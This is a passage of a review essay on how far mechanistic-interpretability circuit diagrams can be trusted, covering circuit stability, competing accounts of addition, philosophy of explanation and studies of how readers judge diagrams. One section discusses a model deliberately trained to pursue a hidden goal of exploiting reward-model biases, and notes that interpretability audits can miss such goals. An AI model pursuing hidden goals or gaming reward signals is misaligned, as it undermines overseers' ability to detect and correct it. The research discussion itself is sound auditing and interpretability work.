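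Neuron circuits have the opposite weakness. Few of their neurons recur across examples, although removing a circuit usually damages its own task much more than other tasks. On the indirect-object task, however, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

If a model reuses few neurons across examples, a schematic of one example, with specific neurons in its boxes, may have little in common with a schematic of the next. The model may still use the same method for each example. A model that looks up digit pairs, for instance, will use different neurons for 36 + 59 and 41 + 22 even if it follows the same procedure.

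Li and Subramani tested features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, even though researchers train features to be meaningful. Sparse autoencoders decompose a model's activity much as the transcoders behind 2025-style schematics do, so the result is a reason for caution about attribution graphs. It doesn't test those graphs directly, because it covers one model and no cross-layer transcoders.

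The conclusions held when the researchers replaced activity with averages instead of zeros. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that require several steps of written reasoning. They also point out that shared parts may be a real and useful property of the model, because a general operation such as retrieving a word from the context can serve many tasks. A figure could then describe the shared operation accurately, and its only error would be presenting the operation as specific to one task.

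### Making a circuit stable

Some of the variation comes from the methods for finding circuits. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the indirect-object sentences, which shouldn't affect the mechanism, a standard method returned different circuits. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with paraphrased prompts.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce this instability by rerunning the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. They keep a connection only if nearly all the runs include it, and they leave out any connection on which the runs disagree. If each subset drops an example with probability $p$, and more than a share $\tau$ of the runs must agree, then changing up to $r$ examples in the original dataset can't alter any of the decisions to keep a connection, where

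$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the defaults for their image experiments, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Larger values of $r$ require dropping more of the data each time, which works only with plenty of examples. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the researchers estimate the level of agreement from a sample of runs.

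On the indirect-object task, the ordinary search needed 30% of GPT-2's connections to reach full accuracy, while the stable version needed 12.9%. On sentences that differed from those used in the search, the ordinary search needed 80% of the connections to reach its best accuracy, while the stable version needed 49%. Most of the unstable connections therefore seem to be unnecessary.

Certification helps researchers publish circuits that others can reproduce. But a stable result can still be one of many valid circuits, or a mixture of two mechanisms that both occur throughout the dataset. The guarantee also applies to only one search method, and Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model's behaviour.

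### Three pictures of addition

Addition shows how different the drawings of one skill can be, and also how much of the difference can come from vocabulary.

Lindsey and colleagues drew Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59 as parallel pathways. One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Another works out the last digit, partly through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they give 95.

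Nikankin and colleagues (2025), whose work Rai and colleagues cite, describe a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. Many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. One neuron might raise the scores of answers between 90 and 100, and another those of answers ending in 5. No neuron computes the sum, but their combined effect gives the correct answer the highest score.

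The third picture is a clock, which Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025. The model represents a number partly as a position on a circle, so adding numbers means adding angles. To add 36 and 59 on a dial with ten marks, the hand starts at 6, the last digit of 36, and moves nine marks for the last digit of 59. It passes the top and stops at 5, the last digit of 95. Dials with other periods help determine the rest of the answer.

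These accounts are more compatible than their diagrams make them look. The clock mainly describes how the model represents numbers, while the bag of rules describes what individual neurons do with them. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 implements one of the rules, and a model would also get that neuron by checking whether the clock's hand points to 5. The two pathways in Haiku could also be two families of rules, one for ranges and one for last digits.

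The three accounts do differ in some details. A neuron that depends only on the final position of the hand would respond to every sum ending in 5. Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 is narrower, so it looks more like an entry in a table than a reading from a dial. Haiku may work differently from the open models used for the other two accounts. The difference could also come from the methods, because transcoder training favours rarely active features, which tend to look like table entries. Comparing all three accounts on the same model, including the wrong answers each one predicts after an intervention, would help to separate these explanations.

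Standard circuit tests are little help here, because they locate the computation without showing how it works. Li and Subramani found that addition was the only task with clearly dedicated components. Removing the components that were in addition's circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Rai and colleagues compared five pairs of addition variants in Llama-3.1-8B and found no pair in which each variant's circuit failed on the other variant. Both results are consistent with all three pictures.

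### When the parts change but the algorithm doesn't

A defender of circuit diagrams can accept much of this and reply that the algorithm matters more than the list of components. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. Individual components of the indirect-object circuit changed, sometimes late in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components for it, and their circuits were more stable. On this view, the 2022 diagram is right about the roles of the heads, even if different heads fill those roles in other models or later in training.

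The reply is a good answer to the finding that circuits share few components, since many different parts could carry out the same steps. It is a weaker answer to Franco and colleagues, who found different inputs to the same head in the same model. The three-step description still applies there, because the model still has to find the name that isn't repeated. But the description has to become more general to fit, and at some point it describes the task rather than how the model solves it.

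How similar two circuits look also depends on what researchers compare. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model that had most of its weights set to zero. The overlap was high when they compared the ten top-scoring attention heads, but low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections. Many heads had tied scores, and the high overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

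Predictions about new inputs are a better test of whether an algorithm has stayed the same. For example, any model that relies on detecting the repeated name should do worse on the sentence in which Mary also has a good day, whichever heads detect the repetition.

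## When leaving out detail makes a diagram misleading

A circuit diagram can omit nearly everything a model computes and still lead a reader to the right answer to their question, but omitting a single connection can lead them to the wrong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that interpretability researchers need philosophers' help with their concepts. Philosophers of science have long studied when leaving out detail is misleading, mostly with examples from biology.

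In 1953, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the energy source for joining amino acids and where in the cell they are joined, but no step that puts them in order. The diagram was a reasonable answer to where the energy comes from. It couldn't explain why a cell makes one protein and not another, because proteins differ in the order of their amino acids.

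### Sketches, schemas and mistakes

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver places models of a mechanism on a scale from sketches, which have gaps, to ideally complete descriptions, which include everything relevant to every aspect of the behaviour. Schemas lie between the two and leave out varying amounts of detail.

The best-known schema in biology, DNA → RNA → protein, shows less than Zamecnik's diagram did, but biologists can now replace each arrow with known chemistry. In 1953, nobody could supply the step missing from Zamecnik's diagram. Readers therefore have to tell a schema from a sketch by whether anyone could fill in the missing details, not by how much detail the drawing shows.

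Gaps do the most harm when readers can't see them. An author can mark a gap with a black box or a question mark, or hide it behind what Craver calls a filler term, such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode" or "represent". A filler term is harmless if someone can replace it with a known process. If nobody can, and people forget that the term was provisional, Craver says they have "only an illusion of understanding".

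Most arrows in an attribution graph pass this check, since "promotes" stands for a number that anyone with the graph can look up. An arrow that carries information from one word to another often fails it, because most graphs don't explain attention. An error node marks a part of the computation that the graph doesn't explain. If the author drops the error nodes and draws the remaining arrows as an unbroken path, readers can't tell that anything is unexplained.

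A diagram can also be wrong rather than incomplete. In 1954, James Watson proposed that amino acids fit into differently shaped holes along a strand of RNA. His proposal was easy to picture and supplied the ordering that Zamecnik's diagram lacked, but it was wrong, and adding detail wouldn't have fixed it. Circuit diagrams can be wrong in the same way. When a cross-layer transcoder turns two steps into one, or when grouping joins unconnected features into a path, the diagram shows something the model doesn't do.

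### Which details count

A more detailed diagram isn't always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding that more detail always improves an explanation, and accepts that an ideally complete one would often be very unwieldy. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) goes further, arguing that even an ideally complete explanation doesn't require maximal detail. But Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that people prefer higher-level explanations only when these are more informative, so such explanations are sometimes better and sometimes worse than detailed ones.

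Craver and David Kaplan propose relevance as the standard. In their definition, which Kohar quotes in *mechanistic explanatory texts*, a complete account of why one outcome, P, happened rather than another, P′, contains all the relevant factors and nothing else.

In the graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway from features for Jordan to "basketball", and another from the word "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The general pathway supports both "basketball" and "football", so a reader who wants to know why the model chose "basketball" over "football" mainly needs the Jordan pathway. Explaining why the model named a sport at all requires the general pathway too.

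This suggests testing any omission by checking whether restoring the missing part would change the answer to the question the figure is meant to address. If it would, the omission is misleading, even if the part is small. Leaving out thousands of features is harmless if restoring them all wouldn't change the answer. The author chooses the question, but Craver points out that it is an objective fact which information is relevant to it. An author therefore can't excuse a missing pathway just by calling the diagram a simplification.

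The test works only for parts that somebody can put back. The philosopher Arnon Levy, whom Kohar also quotes, complains that the theory has no category for a model that is sketchy on purpose. In circuit diagrams, the difference between deliberate and forced omission matters in practice. An author who left out known features can restore them and check, but nobody can restore the contents of an error node. If much of the influence on an answer starts in error nodes, the test may be inconclusive.

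### Four claims about one drawing

How much a diagram can safely leave out depends on how much its author claims. The author might claim that a step occurs, that it matters to the answer, that the diagram shows how the model produced this answer, or that it shows how the model generally does this kind of task.

One of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies shows the difference. They examined a model that developers had deliberately trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training). One of these biases favours chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

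In the graph, features for the reward-model biases promoted "chocolate" only weakly. Stronger pathways came from features for ordinary recipe contexts, such as herbs. When the researchers set the bias features to negative values, the answer changed to "vegetables".

Suppose an author draws only the path from the bias features to "chocolate". Leaving out the herb pathways doesn't make the claim that this step occurs false, because adding them wouldn't make the bias features any less active. The claim could still be false if the author mislabelled the features or if the arrow existed only in the replacement model, but neither error would come from leaving out detail.

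The claim that the step matters also holds up, since the intervention changed the answer. In other cases, a part missing from the diagram can change whether such a claim holds up, because the result of an intervention depends on how the rest of the system reacts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song at once, but permanent damage there disrupts the song only for a while. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions further along, which makes the silenced region look more essential than it is. The backup heads in GPT-2 small have the opposite effect, and someone who didn't know about them could conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

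The diagram is misleading about how the model arrived at "chocolate". It shows only the bias features, which makes the answer look like the pursuit of a hidden goal. When the stronger pathways are included, the answer looks mostly like a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate in any recipe. Lindsey and colleagues think the model picked up this habit in the same training.

The successful intervention can't settle this because, as Hu and colleagues note, an intervention can show that a component is causally relevant without showing its causal role, meaning what it does. The bias features might pick chocolate from all possible ingredients, or they might only tip the balance towards an ingredient that other features already favour. Pushing them to negative values could produce "vegetables" either way. To tell such roles apart, Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what the component is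 thought to do and predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, and what it should leave unchanged.

Researchers who know each component's role still have to find out how the roles depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call organisation. Their example is a region of the mouse brain that becomes active on both sides while the animal waits to make a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either side can therefore keep up the preparation for the movement and restore the other side's activity. A diagram of one side alone would show a real and causally relevant part, but would leave out the arrangement that makes the system robust.

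The claim that a mechanism is general needs evidence from other prompts. The chocolate model also finished a list of law schools by abruptly urging the user to vote (56% of 50 samples) or to call 9-1-1 about crimes (42%), and both behaviors reflect reward-model biases. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the bias features, these rates fell to 0% and 6%. A diagram showing only the bias pathway would therefore explain this response much better than the soup answer, although both come from the same model and involve features for the same biases.

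Removing detail from a diagram doesn't make it apply to more cases. DNA → RNA → protein describes most protein synthesis in most species. RNA → protein, the path in some viruses, is just as abstract but applies to far fewer cases. Similarly, a schematic with its prompt-specific boxes removed may look general even though its evidence comes from one prompt.

### How far the existence-proof defence goes

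Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. This is a good answer to the complaint that they chose their examples selectively, because one clear case of a model planning a rhyme shows that it can, however many other poems the researchers set aside. They also tried to choose each case before running its validation experiments, which reduces the risk that they picked cases because the experiments worked.

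Selecting successful cases limits what the researchers can claim about how common these mechanisms are. They roughly estimate that the method gave no satisfying insight on three quarters of prompts. On those prompts, the model may use similar mechanisms that the tools missed, or mechanisms that don't reduce to a few boxes. The researchers call their cases a biased sample and say they can't guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. Yet they write in the paper's introduction that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps, a claim about frequency that a set of chosen successes can't support by itself.

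Describing the diagrams as subjective simplifications is candid but less useful as a defence. The description applies equally to every figure, so it doesn't help a reader find the omission that would change the answer, such as the shortcut missing from the Dallas figure.

A graph can reveal a model's hidden goal, but failing to find one in a graph is poor evidence that the model has none. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem in a safety audit, this would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

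### Whether there are compact mechanisms to draw

Some critics doubt that choosing a diagram's boxes better would help. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large models probably have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

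They also argue that compression loses edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule handles correctly and where risks often arise. One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument from size applies to explanations of a whole model, which few schematics attempt. An explanation of why a model answered "basketball" and not "football" needs to account for much less. In their own analogy, Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another, because countless small factors contributed, but that there is sometimes an obvious reason, such as the shade of a tree. If models are similar, only some of their answers will have short explanations.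 A success rate of about one in four is consistent with this, although it would also be consistent with most answers having short explanations that poor tools fail to find.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. But this could be true even if most of those explanations were far too long to fit in a diagram.

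The argument about edge cases is harder to answer. It barely weakens a claim about one prompt, but anyone who claims to show how a model generally does a task has to account for unusual inputs. Lindsey and colleagues largely agree with the critics about complexity. They report that describing the model's mechanisms faithfully apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in relatively simple contexts.

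Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, which is called representation engineering. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how they are organised. Hu and colleagues treat the right level of description as a hypothesis to test for each behaviour. Higher-level descriptions also omit things, and the same test applies to them. For example, a pattern that tracks honesty might predict when a model will lie but not explain how it arrives at the lie.

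### Circuits small enough to draw almost whole

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are simple in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

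The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit's parts from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

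The clearest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues write in the caption that they "omit no detail", but also that they left out irrelevant layers and showed only the relevant attention path. By the claim-relative test, these omissions are harmless, because the drawn circuit does the task almost perfectly when everything else in the model is held at its average value.

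They examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even here, the parts had many connections that the explanation didn't use:

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Those parts' connections to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Close a flat or nested list | 6 channels | 283 |
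| Track whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

For the list task, Gao and colleagues left out another 59 neurons and attention channels with 1,217 connections. They also merged some parts that seemed redundant, and they warn that this can hide other functions of those parts.

The list circuit still led to correct predictions about unusual inputs. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, the same two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This partly answers the worry about edge cases, since the researchers used a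 compact diagram to predict some and then confirmed them.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, sparser weights also mean worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott argue.

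It also isn't clear how much the sparse circuits reveal about ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of the dense models in the comparison. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

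## What readers conclude from tidy diagrams

There seems to be no published experiment on what people believe about a model after looking at a circuit schematic. Nobody knows, for instance, how many readers of the Dallas diagram conclude that the route through Texas is the only one, or that the model answers every question about capitals this way. The evidence on readers comes from research on AI explanations, brain images and charts, where several of the best-known findings have failed to replicate.

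### People who use explanations of AI systems

The closest study is probably *Neural Transparency* (2025), which tested an interface that shows non-experts how a chatbot's standing instructions affect activity inside the model. After using the visualisation, participants trusted the system more but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. *Neural Transparency* interprets this as a good sign, because people gained trust from seeing the process without becoming overconfident. But participants may have trusted the system too much, given that they felt no better able to predict it. To find out, researchers would need to compare participants' trust with the system's reliability.

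*CausalXRL* (2026) showed participants figures that look more like circuit schematics, using causal graphs with boxes and arrows to explain how AI agents behaved in a game. Participants gave the graphs of single situations average ratings of 4.38 for confidence and 4.75 for reliability. A graph of the agents' overall strategy scored 4.50 for helping people understand but only 3.75 for containing enough information. It didn't show how strong each arrow was, which the researchers say made it a worse explanation. So some readers notice that a diagram lacks something, at least when researchers ask them whether it is sufficient.

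In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw visual explanations of AI systems with or without text written by a language model. The text raised their average trust rating from 3.76 to 4.01, and a statistical analysis linked part of the increase to a stronger sense of understanding. Both measures are self-reports, so they don't show whether participants understood the systems better.

Professionals can have the same problem. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using standard tools for explaining machine-learning models, and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The charts, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction, are simpler than a circuit.

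Research on interpretability specialists has barely begun. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites people to join a study of their experiences and difficulties with mechanistic interpretability, but it doesn't mention testing what they believe after seeing a figure.

### Explanations that mention smaller parts

A schematic explains a model's answer in terms of the model's smaller parts. People may find such explanations satisfying even when the parts explain nothing. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested this in 2008 with explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation attributed this to people's trouble taking another person's point of view. A bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know.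 Some participants read a version that also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to either explanation.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the original study. Adding brain detail to bad explanations raised their ratings among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students. It had no such effect on 48 experts, who liked good explanations less with the added detail.

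This effect has held up fairly well. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the test on bad explanations five times, with a total of 797 people. Combined with the original data, the brain detail raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.23 to 0.57). The effect isn't due only to the explanations being longer. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found with 322 people that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying.

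Väth and colleagues ran their own online study with 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors, and found that the brain detail helped mainly among less expert participants. In their classroom experiment, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the same finding on a scale from −2 to 2. The brain detail lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the rating of the bad one. The experiment used only one finding, so the result may not generalise, but it shows that technical detail can also put readers off.

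Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect was larger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was. A circuit figure might therefore make readers feel they understand a model without persuading them of much.

It is less clear whether the effect extends beyond neuroscience. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether people prefer any explanation that refers to a more basic level, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. They asked 259 people to rate explanations from six sciences. One explanation said that male lizards bob their heads at rivals to defend their territory, and the more reductive version added that aggression is linked to raised testosterone. On a scale from −3 to 3, reductive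 explanations averaged 1.26 and the others 1.04. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, a gap more than five times as large. For social science, the reductive versions scored slightly lower than the others.

Later attempts to repeat this broader finding have failed. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, couldn't reproduce it in three preregistered experiments, some with the same materials as the original. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought or may be changing over time. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, records another failure, by Boyce and colleagues in 2023. That attempt is weak evidence against the effect because it also found no clear difference between good and bad explanations, which should have been much easier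 to detect.

These experiments add deliberately irrelevant detail, whereas the boxes in a schematic are supposed to help explain the model's behavior. A reader who finds an answer better explained after seeing a tested mechanism may be right. The experiments are more comparable to boxes that add little information. For example, explaining that a model said "Austin" because its "say Austin" features were active almost repeats the observation, and the useful information is what activated those features. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer explanations that also include an uninformative label for the phenomenon.

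The same paper cites findings that people prefer longer explanations and explanations that give more causes. If that holds for diagrams, readers might find a crowded diagram more satisfying than a tidy one, and adding the omitted pathways wouldn't necessarily make them more sceptical.

### Brain images and charts

Research on pictures gives less reason to think that a drawing persuades by its appearance alone. In *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007), 156 students read invented news articles with faulty reasoning. One article concluded that watching television improves maths because watching television and doing maths both use the temporal lobe. Students thought the reasoning made more sense when the article came with a brain image than with a bar chart of the same data or no picture.

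The second experiment, with another 128 students, compared ordinary brain images with a less familiar kind of brain map to check whether the original image had worked only because it was visually complex. Students rated articles with the ordinary image slightly higher, but the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. In the last experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies. Those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations.

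Michael and colleagues repeated the lie-detection experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 on a four-point scale (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

Their data also suggest that expert criticism affects readers' agreement more than a brain image does. In some of the experiments, the article included such criticism. Among online workers who saw no brain image, agreement averaged about 2.92 without the criticism and 2.62 with it, a difference around four times the size of the image effect. This comparison is rougher than a randomized one because the two groups took part in separate experiments. McCabe and Castel did assign readers to each version at random and found no significant effect of criticism on agreement with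 the conclusion, but their sample was much smaller.

In 2014, Tal and Wansink reported that adding a trivial chart to a text about a drug made people believe more strongly that the drug worked, apparently because charts look scientific. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017) reported four replications with 623 people. Adding a chart did not make the text more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so. The chart did seem to help people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only very slightly.

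These results are evidence against the simplest worry about circuit schematics, that any technical-looking picture makes people believe the text beside it. They are weaker evidence about a schematic that is itself the explanation, because the brain image and the chart only repeated information in the text. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a brain image may have little effect because most people can't connect it to anything they know. But the Dallas diagram contains only familiar words, in an order that matches how a person might work out the answer.

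### Figures that hide variation

The details a figure leaves out may influence readers more than there being a figure at all. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) showed 136 people the same data as a bar chart, a line graph, a scatter plot or text. The data showed only a correlation, for example between eating breakfast and getting good grades. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement that one thing caused the other averaged 76.6 for the bar chart and 67.3 for the scatter plot. When people described the data in their own words, they drew a causal conclusion from 34% of bar charts and 21% of scatter plots.

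The bar chart had reduced the data to two averages, so Xiong and colleagues tested the effect of averaging with another 129 people. They removed the topics and split the data into 2, 8 or 16 groups:

| Number of groups | Agreement that X causes Y | Agreement that X and Y are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.8 | 92.3 |
| 8 | 83.0 | 92.3 |
| 16 | 63.7 | 69.8 |

When the data were averaged into 16 groups instead of 2, belief in a cause fell by about 21 points, and belief in the correlation fell by about as much. The simplest interpretation is that averaging made the relationship look stronger, and people who saw a stronger relationship were more willing to call it causal. The pattern also varied with the type of chart. With bar charts, people were most likely to see a cause when there were 8 groups.

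Arrows in a circuit diagram represent causal effects, and interventions often support that reading. Readers are therefore more likely to misjudge how strong an effect is than to mistake a correlation for a cause. A figure that shows a few clear arrows and omits hundreds of weak ones could make the drawn route look more dominant than it is, much as showing two averages made a noisy relationship look clean.

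Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, studied what people conclude when a chart hides differences within a group. They showed 329 people the wages of waiting staff in four groups, either as bars showing each group's average or as dots showing individual workers. Neither chart gave a reason for the differences between groups. Yet people who saw the bars agreed more strongly, by 7.1 points out of 100, with statements that, for example, one group probably worked harder.

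A follow-up with 434 people used dots for the averages, so that the shape of the bars couldn't explain the result. Agreement was 7.3 points higher when people saw only the averages than when they also saw the range of individual outcomes. It was 5.1 points higher with averages alone than when every individual outcome was shown, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

A supernode can hide the same kind of variation, as the mixed box for Michael Jordan does. Readers who see one box may assume that its contents are alike and do the same job. Holder and Xiong's results make this plausible, but beliefs about groups of people involve stereotypes that don't apply to features in a model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

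There is also a little research on diagrams with missing arrows. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people's judgements of causal diagrams varied with whether the diagram included a link between two variables. An experiment on circuit figures would need to compare versions with and without pathways like the Dallas shortcut.

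A figure's subject can affect readers' conclusions more than its design does. In Xiong and colleagues' first experiment, the plausibility of the causal claim explained about ten times as much of the variation in people's answers as the type of chart did. The Dallas account is very plausible because a person would also find the state and then its capital. Readers might therefore accept the two steps just as readily from a sentence, and if so, changing the drawing would do little to correct their conclusions.

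### Feeling that one understands

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write down how each one worked, step by step. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories, and strongest for systems whose workings people can see.

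Circuit schematics have some of the same properties. They make a hidden process visible, and a reader can follow every arrow without being able to explain what any of them does. Someone who feels they understand "Texas → say Austin" might struggle to explain how the Texas features make "Austin" in particular more likely, or what would happen if those features were off.

Experts can also mistake empty explanations for good ones. Väth and colleagues point to research suggesting that expertise can create an illusion of competence. In their online study, good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, and explanations that merely repeated the finding averaged 0.20. Some academics with years of experience gave the empty explanations 2 or 3 points. A reader's satisfaction with a figure is therefore a poor measure of whether it explains anything, and an expert's approval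 is only somewhat better.

### When simpler figures teach better

Much educational research supports leaving things out. The psychologist Richard Mayer and his collaborators found that people usually learn more from lessons that exclude interesting but irrelevant material. In a set of experiments from 1998, Harp and Mayer taught students how lightning forms. Students whose lesson also included stories and pictures about lightning strikes remembered less of the explanation and did worse on problems that required applying it.

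Diagrams of mechanisms can also help readers. Michael and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Mayer and Gallini, which found that pictures helped people with little background knowledge understand and remember how devices such as a bicycle pump work. The useful pictures showed both the parts and how each part changes as the device operates. A circuit schematic is meant to show the same things about a model.

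Mayer's tests measure whether learners remember an explanation and can use it to solve new problems. They don't measure whether learners think the explanation is complete, or would notice if the drawing left out a second valve in the pump. The teacher already knows how a pump works, so anything the lesson omits is irrelevant to the explanation. In a circuit schematic, however, the omitted parts may include another mechanism that produces the same answer, and the author may not know what the error nodes contain.

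The two lines of research are therefore compatible. Removing features that mark a prompt as a maths problem could help readers learn how a model picks the last digit of a sum, as Mayer's results suggest. Removing the direct route from Dallas to Austin could help them remember the two-step route but mislead them about how much the answer depends on that route. A study that measured only memory would count both omissions as improvements.

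### How the Dallas figure has travelled

Anthropic's own post for the general public left out the shortcut in the Dallas example, so the caveat was lost before any journalist could have dropped it. The post's general warning about the method is easier to repeat elsewhere than a specific caveat, but readers can't learn from it that the model had a second route to this answer.

Some later researchers have built the simplified account into their tests. Patel and colleagues, for example, tested their grouping program on capital cities and gave it credit for finding the intermediate place but not for finding a shortcut, so the test rewards programs for reproducing the simplified account.

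Other researchers have gone back to the full graph. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the Dallas graph a "classic" and describes how its author printed out the activity of the graph's features and spent several days annotating them by hand. That work led to a new hypothesis about how to examine such graphs.

Researchers have treated the rhyme-planning figure more critically. Maar and colleagues, Ma and Rui, and Nainani and colleagues all tested whether it holds for other models, and most of those models worked differently.

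These few cases don't show how often caveats disappear, and nobody seems to have counted. The brain-image research shows that even academics can badly misreport a finding. Michael and colleagues say that McCabe and Castel did not overstate their findings, but that many who cited them did. One medical paper called brain images "extremely misleading", and an education paper extended the claim to teachers and scientists, although the participants had been students. At the time, McCabe and Castel's study was receiving nearly 40 citations a year, and Michael and colleagues found no published successful replication.

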